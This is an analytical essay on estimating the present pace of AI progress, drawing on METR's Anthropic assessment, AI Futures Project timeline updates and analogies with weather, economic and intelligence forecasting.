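The first step divides the growth of effective compute between training compute and algorithms. Suppose training compute adds $c$ doublings a year and algorithms add $a$. If total growth doubles and compute grows as before, algorithms now have to add $2(c + a) - c$, which is $2a + c$. The progress of algorithms must therefore speed up by a factor of

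$$\frac{2a + c}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}.$$

If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to AI progress, the factor is 3. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, it is 2.5. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 as a reasonable range, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. The factor also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain too. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the factor is 2.7 if algorithms improve tenfold a year and 3.5 if they improve threefold.

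The second step is to work out how much labour this takes. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour and compute for experiments are equally important, so each has an exponent of 0.5 in a Cobb-Douglas formula. If compute for experiments grows as before, doubling the rate at which algorithms improve takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

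She thinks the current figure is probably higher, around 10 times. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour, while the number of human researchers is growing at about its old rate. The speed-up from AI must therefore keep increasing to hold progress at twice the old pace. She calls the estimate very uncertain but notes that it is close to the 12 times in Anthropic's Slack polls.

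That agreement is weak support, since the 2025 trial showed that such impressions can be far off. Running the calculation forwards is a more useful check. The table below uses Greenblatt's version of the formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and again assumes that compute grows as before. It doesn't account for easy ideas running out, which would lower the results.

| Source of the labour estimate | Speed-up of labour | Speed-up of algorithms | Speed-up of overall progress |
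|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's best guess, July | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October | 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 to 2.9 |

*The ranges in the last column run from compute and algorithms contributing equally before AI to algorithms contributing twice as much.*

METR's assessment implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7, which would need labour to be four or five times as fast. This is more than Kwa's estimate and much less than the polls' figures. Models improved between July and October, which could explain part of the difference from Kwa. Staff also seem likely to overrate their own gains, as the developers in the trial did.

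### Who paid for the experiments?

Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably grew faster. If AI lets researchers test three times as many ideas, a sensible company will give them about three times as much compute to test them with. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

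If the two grow in step, a given speed-up of algorithms takes much less extra labour.

| Assumption | Labour needed for twice the algorithmic progress | Labour needed for three times |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: equal exponents, compute grows as before | 4 | 9 |
| Greenblatt's exponents, compute grows as before | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Tadepalli: compute for experiments rises in step with labour | 2 | 3 |

Under Tadepalli's assumption, Kwa's estimate of 2.5 would be enough, or nearly enough, to double Anthropic's overall progress, without anyone needing to work ten times as fast.

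Tadepalli also divides the credit differently, using Greenblatt's exponents to attribute 55% of the gain in algorithms to labour and 45% to compute. Under this split, 44 percentage points of METR's 80% come from AI's help to researchers and 36 from the extra compute.

One reply is that Anthropic only had a reason to move so much compute into experiments because AI could write the code for them, so the whole 80% is still due to AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted it this way. The two ways of counting measure different things. If AI and compute for experiments both triple, algorithms improve three times as fast. If Anthropic then lost its AI tools but kept the compute, algorithms would improve only 1.6 times as fast as originally. If it kept the tools but lost the extra compute, they would improve 1.8 times as fast. Losing either would remove more than half of the gain, so each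 can look like the main cause.

A more serious objection is that extra compute gets more expensive as a company uses more of it, because the company has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives Tadepalli's answer that the marginal cost of compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling in use for AI's share to reach 80%. Tadepalli also argues that a company that decides every month how to divide its compute would not take a year to adjust.

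The staff interviews give Tadepalli some support, since one researcher told METR that ideas and compute, and no longer code, held them back. But METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next 12 months, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. Tadepalli's argument shows what a company with Anthropic's incentives would do, but he has no data on what Anthropic did. Anthropic's records of the compute used for experiments each month could settle much of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measures that the company has begun to publish, but a single snapshot can't show how the allocation changed while progress was speeding up.

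## What happens to an AI forecast when the estimate of the present is corrected?

A forecaster who extends a trend can be wrong about its present level or its growth rate. An error in the level shifts every forecast date by the same amount, while an error in the rate shifts distant dates more than near ones.

Suppose the best time horizon is now 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate for public models. The time until it reaches a target is

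$$t = d \log_2 \frac{H}{h},$$

where $d$ is the doubling time, $h$ is the present time horizon and $H$ is the target. A time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, is 6.2 doublings away, which takes 22 months. If the true present is 54 hours, one of those doublings has already happened and the date moves 3.6 months closer. If the present is 27 hours but doubling takes five months, the date moves almost nine months further away.

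| Present time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 22 months | 31 months |
| 54 hours | 19 months | 26 months |

*Time until a 2,000-hour time horizon.*

For near targets, the starting level matters more than the growth rate. The slower rate adds 1.4 months per doubling, so it takes about 2.6 doublings to change the forecast date as much as starting from half the true level does. The two effects are equal for a target of about 160 hours, or four weeks of work.

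The rate can also change over time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 2,000-hour time horizon arrives in 17 months instead of 22. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in the acceleration can move the dates dramatically.

### When one surprise corrects both

A single surprising measurement doesn't show whether the estimated level or the estimated growth rate was wrong. Suppose a forecaster expected ability to grow by three doublings over the past year, with a typical error of one doubling, and knew last year's level to within half a doubling. A new measurement, also good to half a doubling, comes in 1.5 doublings above the first guess. A Kalman filter that tracks both quantities raises the level by 1.25 doublings and the rate by one doubling a year, so the estimated doubling time falls from four months to three. The filter can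 correct the rate without a direct measurement of it because a rate that was too low would have made the first guess too low, just as the airport thermometer corrected the estimated temperature in the town.

How the correction is divided between the level and the rate depends on the errors the forecaster assumes. If the forecaster had trusted the rate to within half a doubling a year and last year's level only to within 1.5 doublings, the same measurement would raise the estimate of the current level by 1.36 doublings and the rate by only 0.14 doublings a year. Forecasters using these two sets of assumptions would nearly agree about the present but disagree about next year.

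Forecasters make similar corrections informally. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises its estimate of time horizons on easily checked software tasks from about 4 times those on METR's suite to about 20 times. It also changes its forecast for progress in 2026 from a bit slower than in 2025 to faster, partly because more useful AI today speeds up the research that produces tomorrow's AI.

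The AI Futures Project made a correction of this kind in April 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added METR's newest measurements and shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding, from three years of work to one. His median date for that milestone, defined as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

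The shorter doubling time probably accounted for more of the correction than the lower target did. On a plain exponential starting from the 70 minutes of Claude Opus 4.6, a target of three years of work is 12.3 doublings away, so cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the forecast forward by about 18 months. Lowering the target to one year then brings it forward by about 6 more. The project's own model is more complicated, and its date moved by only about a year and a half in total.

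### The correction of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come mainly from a simulation called the AI Futures Model. When the group rebuilt it in December 2025, the forecast date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), a significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

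In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. A comment on the blog Second Thoughts quotes a much lower figure for AI's help to researchers, 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier and that they were somewhat more confident in them.

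METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the assessment implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

The group's new estimate of the AI-driven speed-up, 1.7, was also ahead of the scenario. The group used its model to roughly reproduce AI 2027, and 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that this version reached 1.7 only around April 2027. Some of the change since February came from real growth in what AI could do, not from correcting the estimate. But the speed-up was the part of the present that outsiders could observe least, and the group's estimate of it went from far behind the scenario to five months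 ahead.

The forecasters mainly wanted to predict when the *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. To update that forecast, the group kept the model and the ranges for its unknown parameters, and discarded every simulated history that didn't match the speed-up implied by METR's estimate. In half of the remaining histories, the superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027.

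The group then added a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the date later, even though 1.2 was higher than the May value in most of the histories that reached 1.7 in November. Those histories were rising very steeply, and requiring 1.2 in May removed many of the steepest ones. The second condition therefore corrected the rate of increase, after the first had corrected the level.

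The group also tried simpler methods, most of which ignore any further speed-up from automation.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model, filtered on 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Model, filtered on 1.2 in May as well | Later than February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
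| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

*Median or central dates from Lifland and colleagues.*

The two dates in the third row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. Those in the fourth row depend on whether staff's own estimates are right or whether AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence within about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

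The overall forecast did not simply adopt the February date. It was that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It also included a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecast.

### A crude particle filter

The AI Futures Project's method resembles a particle filter, with each simulated history as a particle. But it gives a history a weight of one if it matches the observation and zero if it does not, instead of giving it more weight the better it fits.

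If the group ran 1,000 histories from Kokotajlo's forecast, fewer than 40 would reach 1.7, and even fewer would land close to it. A median of so few histories is noisy, but the group can fix that by running more simulations. A harder problem is that the histories close to 1.7 all come from the edge of the original range, where the forecasters had the least reason to set the parameters carefully.

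The filter also treats METR's estimate of 1.7 as exact, although METR thought the overall pace could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Suppose the estimate has a typical error of 0.4, and the August forecast for November had been a bell curve centred on 1.25 with a typical error of 0.25, which puts just under 4% of its probability at 1.7 or above. The weight on METR's estimate is then 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.4²), or 0.28, so the analysis is 1.38. A forecaster who combined the two this way would have accepted less than a third of the correction.

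METR's estimate is less surprising than the 4% suggests. The 4% is the chance that the *true* speed-up would be at least 1.7. From the same numbers, an estimate as uncertain as METR's had about a one in six chance of coming out at 1.7 or more, which is not unusual enough to show that anything had gone wrong.

A forecaster could reasonably move further toward METR's estimate, because a model that gives a probability under 4% to something careful outside investigators think has happened may have too narrow a range. If the typical error of the August forecast was really 0.5, METR's estimate gets a weight of about 0.61 and the analysis rises to 1.52.

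The observation may also be wrong. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration since October 2025 was 1.4 instead of 1.9. If AI still supplied 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.3, close to the middle of the bell curve above. The public can check the 1.9 against a published chart, but the filter uses the 1.7, which also depends on the 80%. The AI Futures Project acknowledged, according to 凤凰网, that there is much less public evidence for the 80%, and so for the 1.7.

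Another test is to check the surviving histories' other assumptions. In the median history, AI's *research taste*, its judgement about which experiments are worth running, matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. This seems too high, because METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, and that public models designed no useful AI evaluations. Neither finding measures research taste directly, and the second covers only public models, but both suggest that the filter matched the speed-up for the wrong reason.

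A filter that only selects among histories the model generated can't add a mechanism the model lacks. The group looked for reasons its model had been wrong, including badly chosen parameters and design faults, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. If the design is at fault, the February date has no clear meaning, because the same design produced it.

### What the critics disputed

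Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026), he argues that much of the speed-up probably came from extra compute for experiments. Using Ryan Greenblatt's model of research, he calculates that doubling this compute relative to its old trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Removing that from the 1.7-fold speed-up leaves about 1.4 or 1.5 for AI. In the bell-curve example, 16 to 27% of histories would reach that level.

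The AI Futures Model couldn't have produced this explanation. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post that builds on the model, notes that the model's projection of compute growth is fixed and does not respond to progress. When the group selected histories with a high speed-up, the speed-up therefore had to come from other factors, such as better research taste.

Tadepalli also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff that AI made them about 12 times faster. He works out what even a sevenfold speed-up would imply. With Greenblatt's exponents for labour and compute, working seven times as fast is worth

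$$7^{0.55/0.45} \approx 10.8$$

times as much compute for experiments. Anthropic would then rather lose 91% of that compute than its best AI models. By a similar calculation, it would rather fire 98% of its researchers.

OpenAI asked its researchers about trades like these. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for labour and about 1.1 times for overall progress.

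This question is better than asking people how much faster they feel, because it makes them compare AI with something they would miss. But it measures the gain over GPT-5.2, so it leaves out the help that model already gave. It also covers OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be somewhat higher than 1.1.

His other objections are to conclusions drawn from the speed-up. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, and he argues that it doesn't show whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else. People who expect slow progress often think that data from the outside world will be the bottleneck in those other areas. He also thinks Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier is evidence against the idea that the company with the best internal models must pull ahead.

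The post by ronbodkin quantifies the bottleneck argument by splitting research taste into two skills. The first is judging which small-scale results will hold in large training runs, which is easy to check and so easy to train. The second is judging whether a good score means that the model is really better, which is hard to check. If both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, AI that is better than top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. Nobody has measured the second rate, and we could not work it out even from a perfect estimate of the present speed-up.

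Naam also disputes the rate, using different evidence. He reports that the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. This is a useful check because the tasks are real work, but Anthropic has not published comparable data, so the check can't show whether Anthropic sped up.

Others thought that METR's report should not have been such a surprise. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. But he thinks many were fixing an earlier failure to update on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed. In a well-run assimilation system, the corrections average zero, and a run of corrections in one direction suggests that the first guess has a bias. In April, August and November, the AI Futures Project moved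 its dates earlier, slightly in August and by much more in November. But it had moved them later during 2025, so three corrections in a row are only weak evidence of a bias. Tadepalli suspects a bias in the opposite direction and calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric".

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which supports the faster forecasts. Most of the disagreement is about whether 1.7 is the right starting value and whether it will keep rising. METR's public evidence is more informative about the starting value than about whether it will keep rising.

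### Did earlier forecasts start from the wrong place?

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows both kinds of error. When she wrote it, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

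Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. By early March Cotra guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. Her January forecast implied a doubling time of about five months. Extending 12 hours from February at that rate gives about 50 hours by December, and reaching 100 instead would take a doubling time of about three and a half months. Measured in doublings, about half of her revision comes from the new starting point and half from a faster rate.

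Anthropic probably already had some version of Opus 4.6 in mid-January, so her starting point was out of date when she published it, though she could not have known by how much. But the March revision may have gone too far, because it relied heavily on one very uncertain measurement. METR's November figure of 27 hours, on different tasks, is much closer to her January forecast than to the revised one.

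A larger test was a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. The website AI Digest ran it between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results after the year ended. Most respondents who reported experience in AI had five years or less. Cotra came third overall. The median forecasts were nearly right on METR's test of machine learning research (1.1 against a result of 1.13) and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%).

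Forecasts of FrontierMath scores show how much an up-to-date starting point can help. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that the median forecast made before the announcement was passed before 2025 began. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. This is close to a data-withholding experiment, although different people answered before and after.

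On three other questions, the survey's starting figures were out of date or not comparable with the final results. The last column below shows roughly what the median forecast would have been if respondents had expected the same growth from a better starting figure.

| Question | Starting figure given | Better figure | Median forecast | Result | Same growth from better figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
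| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $22 billion |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 45% | 62% | 82% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software tasks) | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 80.9% | 83% |

*For the two benchmarks, "same growth" means multiplying the odds of success by the same factor.*

The starting figure for OpenAI's revenue dated from August 2024. Epoch AI correctly argues in its review that the outdated figure explains only part of the forecast error, since many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew about 4.8-fold. But the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the better starting figure. That would have closed about half of the proportional gap between the median forecast and actual revenue.

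AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. Correcting the starting score removes nine points of the forecast's 20-point error. Epoch AI attributes the rest to respondents who did not extend the trend and to others who thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores.

SWE-bench went the other way. The 71.7% was o3's score with five attempts at each problem, but the survey counted only single attempts. The best single-attempt score was about 62%, and the same growth from there gives a forecast within two points of the result. I would not give this case much weight, because some respondents worked from the 55% that the survey first listed.

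In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

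Todd attributes his forecasting errors mostly to misjudging the rate of progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also underestimated small gains on benchmarks where progress is steady in proportional terms. On such a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

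Todd's record on time horizons was better. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that prediction was on track.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027 at 7%. One of his errors was in the rate, because he had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. He had also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, and a more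 accurate FrontierMath score would not have corrected that.

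## Where does the comparison with weather fail?

Data assimilation gives a good answer only if the error estimates that go into it are right. Weather centres can check their estimates every few hours, but AI forecasters mostly can't. The companies that know most about the present state of AI also decide how much of it outsiders see.

### Errors of unknown size

Meteorologists can work out the typical errors of a thermometer and of the first guess from past readings. In the airport example, the average squared error is 4 for the first guess and 1 for the thermometer, so the squared difference between them should average 5. If it averages 8 over thousands of readings, at least one of the two errors is larger than the centre thought.

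To find out which, the centre compares the differences at pairs of stations. Two thermometers have unrelated errors, but first guesses for nearby places tend to be wrong together, so any covariance between the differences comes from the first guess. As the stations get closer together, this covariance rises towards 4, which is the variance of the first guess's errors. The remaining 1 is the variance of the thermometers' errors.

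This takes many readings. An average squared error calculated from ten independent differences is typically off by about 45%, and one from 10,000 by about 1.4%. For the AI-driven speed-up, the AI Futures Project had only one outside estimate, METR's, to compare with its August forecast, and one difference can't show which of the two was further from the truth.

Misjudging the size of the errors also makes the stated uncertainty wrong, as *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* (2018) illustrates with a simple model. If forecasters think the airport thermometer is twice as accurate as it is, only about 63% of their analyses will fall within the range they expect to contain 90%. The same review calls it "a strong assumption" that the model and the observations are unbiased.

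Weather centres correct for bias using a few measurements they trust, such as balloon readings, which Francis (2023) calls anchor observations in *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction*. No measurement of AI is as trustworthy. Benchmarks can favour models that developers have tuned to them, and staff can overrate how much AI helps them, so neither is a safe basis for correcting the other.

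### Data that are missing for a reason

The gaps in weather data mostly depend on geography rather than on the weather. A stretch of the South Pacific has no weather station because nobody lives there. Ships are one exception, since they steer around storms and so report too much fair weather, but whether a satellite sees a storm does not depend on the storm.

In AI, evidence is often missing because of what a forecaster wants to know. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was so capable. It also told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so evidence was more likely to be redacted if it explained what speeds up research. Cotra called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, although Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI.

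Selective publication can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company's true speed-up is 1.5, and it has ten independent internal measurements, each with a typical error of 0.4. If it publishes only the three highest, their average will be about 1.9. Averaging the published numbers does not remove the error, even though the company reported each one honestly.

Outsiders often can't tell which way selection biases what they see. OpenAI recently published the *log-perplexity* of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case from OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. These figures are real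 information about something outsiders can't observe directly, but OpenAI chose the measure, the text and the publication date, and part of the faster fall could come from training on more code that resembles its own.

Participants in a study can also select what researchers see. In METR's attempt to repeat its trial of AI coding tools, developers chose which tasks to submit before learning whether they could use AI on them. Some left out tasks that they would hate to do without AI, according to METR (2026). These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial would have underestimated its benefit.

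A lack of reports can be evidence that something hasn't happened, if people would have reported it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately show this. METR relied partly on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That argument is fairly good for a released model, which thousands of people are trying out, but much weaker for an unreleased one, because the only people who could report such automation work for the developer or its partners.

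### Checks that come late or never

A weather centre finds out quickly when its estimates are wrong, because new observations arrive within hours. Suppose an estimate has a bias half as large as its typical random error. After about 16 independent checks, the average error will be two standard errors from zero, the usual sign that something is wrong. A centre that produces an analysis every six hours gets 16 checks at one place in four days, or somewhat longer because successive errors are related. A group that revises its AI forecast every three months needs four years to get that many.

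Some estimates of AI's present state will never be checked. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic continued to change the model afterward. Unless Anthropic saved that version and lets someone test it again, the estimate of 17.4 hours will stay as uncertain as it was in March.

The AI-driven speed-up compares a developer's progress with what it would have been without AI, which not even the developer can observe. Temperature at an airport has a true value, and a better thermometer would measure it more accurately. A better record of Anthropic's research would narrow the range of estimates for the speed-up, but any estimate would still depend on a model of how research works.

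### No agreed unit

A balloon and a satellite can both estimate temperature. If they disagree about the same air, at least one of them is wrong. Two measures of AI can both be right even when they disagree, because they measure different abilities.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. On METR's time horizons, the acceleration was 40% and came in October of that year. Todd notes that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend by Epoch AI's index but about six months of progress ahead of it by Anthropic's own version.

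AI also lacks equations of motion, so Epoch AI tried seven different curves on its data, from a straight line to an exponential.

### How other fields estimate the present

Economists do not know how large the economy is today. Statistical agencies publish their first estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) some weeks after the quarter ends and then revise it for years. In the meantime, economists *nowcast*, or estimate the present, from monthly figures such as factory output and retail sales. Some nowcasting models use the Kalman filter, so data assimilation carries over well from weather to economics.

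The *output gap* is much harder to estimate. It is the difference between what the economy produces and its potential output, which is what it could produce without pushing up inflation. Nobody can measure potential output directly. When its growth slowed in the early 1970s, policymakers were slow to notice, so they thought the economy had much more room to expand than it did.

The economist Athanasios Orphanides showed how much this mattered. Orphanides (2003), in *The quest for prosperity without inflation*, set the figures available in the middle of each quarter from 1966 against those calculated from data available at the end of 1994. The effect on policy is easiest to see in the *Taylor rule*, a well-known formula for setting interest rates:

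$$i = 2 + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5\,y,$$

where $i$ is the interest rate, $\pi$ is inflation and $y$ is the output gap, all in percent. With inflation at 6% and no gap, the rule gives 10%. If officials wrongly believe that output is 8% below potential, it gives 6%, which is low enough to feed inflation. Orphanides found that the rule, applied to the data of the time, would have set rates close to those that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, actually chose. A sensible rule would therefore not have prevented the mistake.

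The size of the error was hard to see afterwards, because economists usually study the revised figures. Output gaps calculated from final data look useful for predicting inflation, but most of that usefulness disappears with the estimates forecasters had at the time. Anyone who tests a method of forecasting AI on today's corrected record of past models will overrate the method in the same way.

Better measurement was only part of the response. In *Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations*, Orphanides and Williams conclude that fine-tuning the economy might have worked if officials had known the natural rate of unemployment, the rate consistent with stable inflation. Since they did not, central banks came to rely less on such estimates and focused on keeping prices stable. In another paper, they argue that this approach would have kept a fairly mild bout of inflation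 from becoming stagflation (high inflation with high unemployment).

Epidemiologists work from data that arrive late. Suppose 1% of people infected with a virus die of it, on average three weeks after catching it. Ten deaths today then mean that about 1,000 people caught the virus three weeks ago. If infections double every three and a half days, about 64,000 people are catching it now. If they double every five days, the figure is about 18,000. Even if the death count is exact, the estimate of current infections varies by a factor of 3.5 depending on the assumed growth rate. Estimating the present state of AI by adding an assumed lead to the best public model has the same weakness.

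Counts of positive tests arrive sooner, but they depend on who gets tested. In April 2020 Britain's Office for National Statistics began testing a random sample of households, whether or not anyone felt ill. It estimated that 4.9 million people in the United Kingdom had Covid-19 in the week ending 26 March 2022. Days later the government ended free testing for most people in England, and case counts became nearly useless as a guide to infections, but the survey continued. Many households refused to take part, so the sample was never perfectly random. Still, the statisticians chose whom to ask, whereas nobody outside an AI company can choose which of its models or experiments to look at.

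Cold War intelligence is the closest parallel, because the Soviet Union was hiding things on purpose. American analysts had seen little of the country from the air, so they estimated its force of long-range missiles partly from how many it could have built. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged high estimates by boasting about production. In June 1961 a national estimate put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, and the Air Force's intelligence staff thought it was larger. By September, analysts had used photographs from the new Corona satellites to reduce the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

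The satellites solved the problem because launch sites are large and hard to hide. Satellite images now help outsiders estimate computing power in the same way, but they can't show how good a model is. Intelligence agencies also printed dissents alongside the main estimate, so readers could see that the Air Force disagreed. AI forecasters could easily do the same, and METR did something similar when it wrote that "most" of its team shared the main conclusion.

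### Are forecasts worthless if the present is unknown?

Despite these problems, the history of weather forecasting is a reason not to put off forecasting AI until outsiders can see inside the companies. In the early 1980s, forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere started from a much poorer analysis than northern ones, but this shortened their useful range by only about two days. Some forecasts barely depend on the starting state. For example, we can predict that next July in London will be warmer than next January without knowing today's weather.

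Uncertainty about the present state of AI is large but limited. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the pace stayed constant, the next two years would bring 31 to 72 months of progress at the old pace. That range is too wide to predict when a milestone will be reached, but it excludes a return to the old pace, which some people would otherwise plan for.

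The sceptics have a better case about decisions that depend on one precise figure. Officials in the 1970s would have done better to ignore the output gap than to treat their estimate as exact. Similarly, a policy that takes effect when the AI-driven speed-up reaches a factor of 2 is unreliable if careful investigators can't tell 1.3 from 3.

### Is a steady trend in public data enough?

The opposite view is that hidden models don't matter much, because they will be released eventually and public scores will show the trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gave this view some support in November 2026. According to its pseudonymous writer, the acceleration at Anthropic is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index, without any internal models. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and progress in Anthropic's did the same in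 late 2025. Each company's trend was roughly straight before and after its speedup. So two companies each sped up once, and each was in the lead afterwards, rather than the industry's leading edge speeding up twice.

This is a good argument for following companies separately. Todd found the same pattern in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total.

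If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's speed-up came from a training method that arrived late, and its pace may now stay at about twice the old one. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising. The public record isn't yet enough to tell these explanations apart.

| Time from now | Pace stays at 2 | Pace rises steadily from 2 to 4 over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 13.5 |
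| 1 year | 24 | 30 |
| 2 years | 48 | 72 |

*Progress in months at the old pace.*

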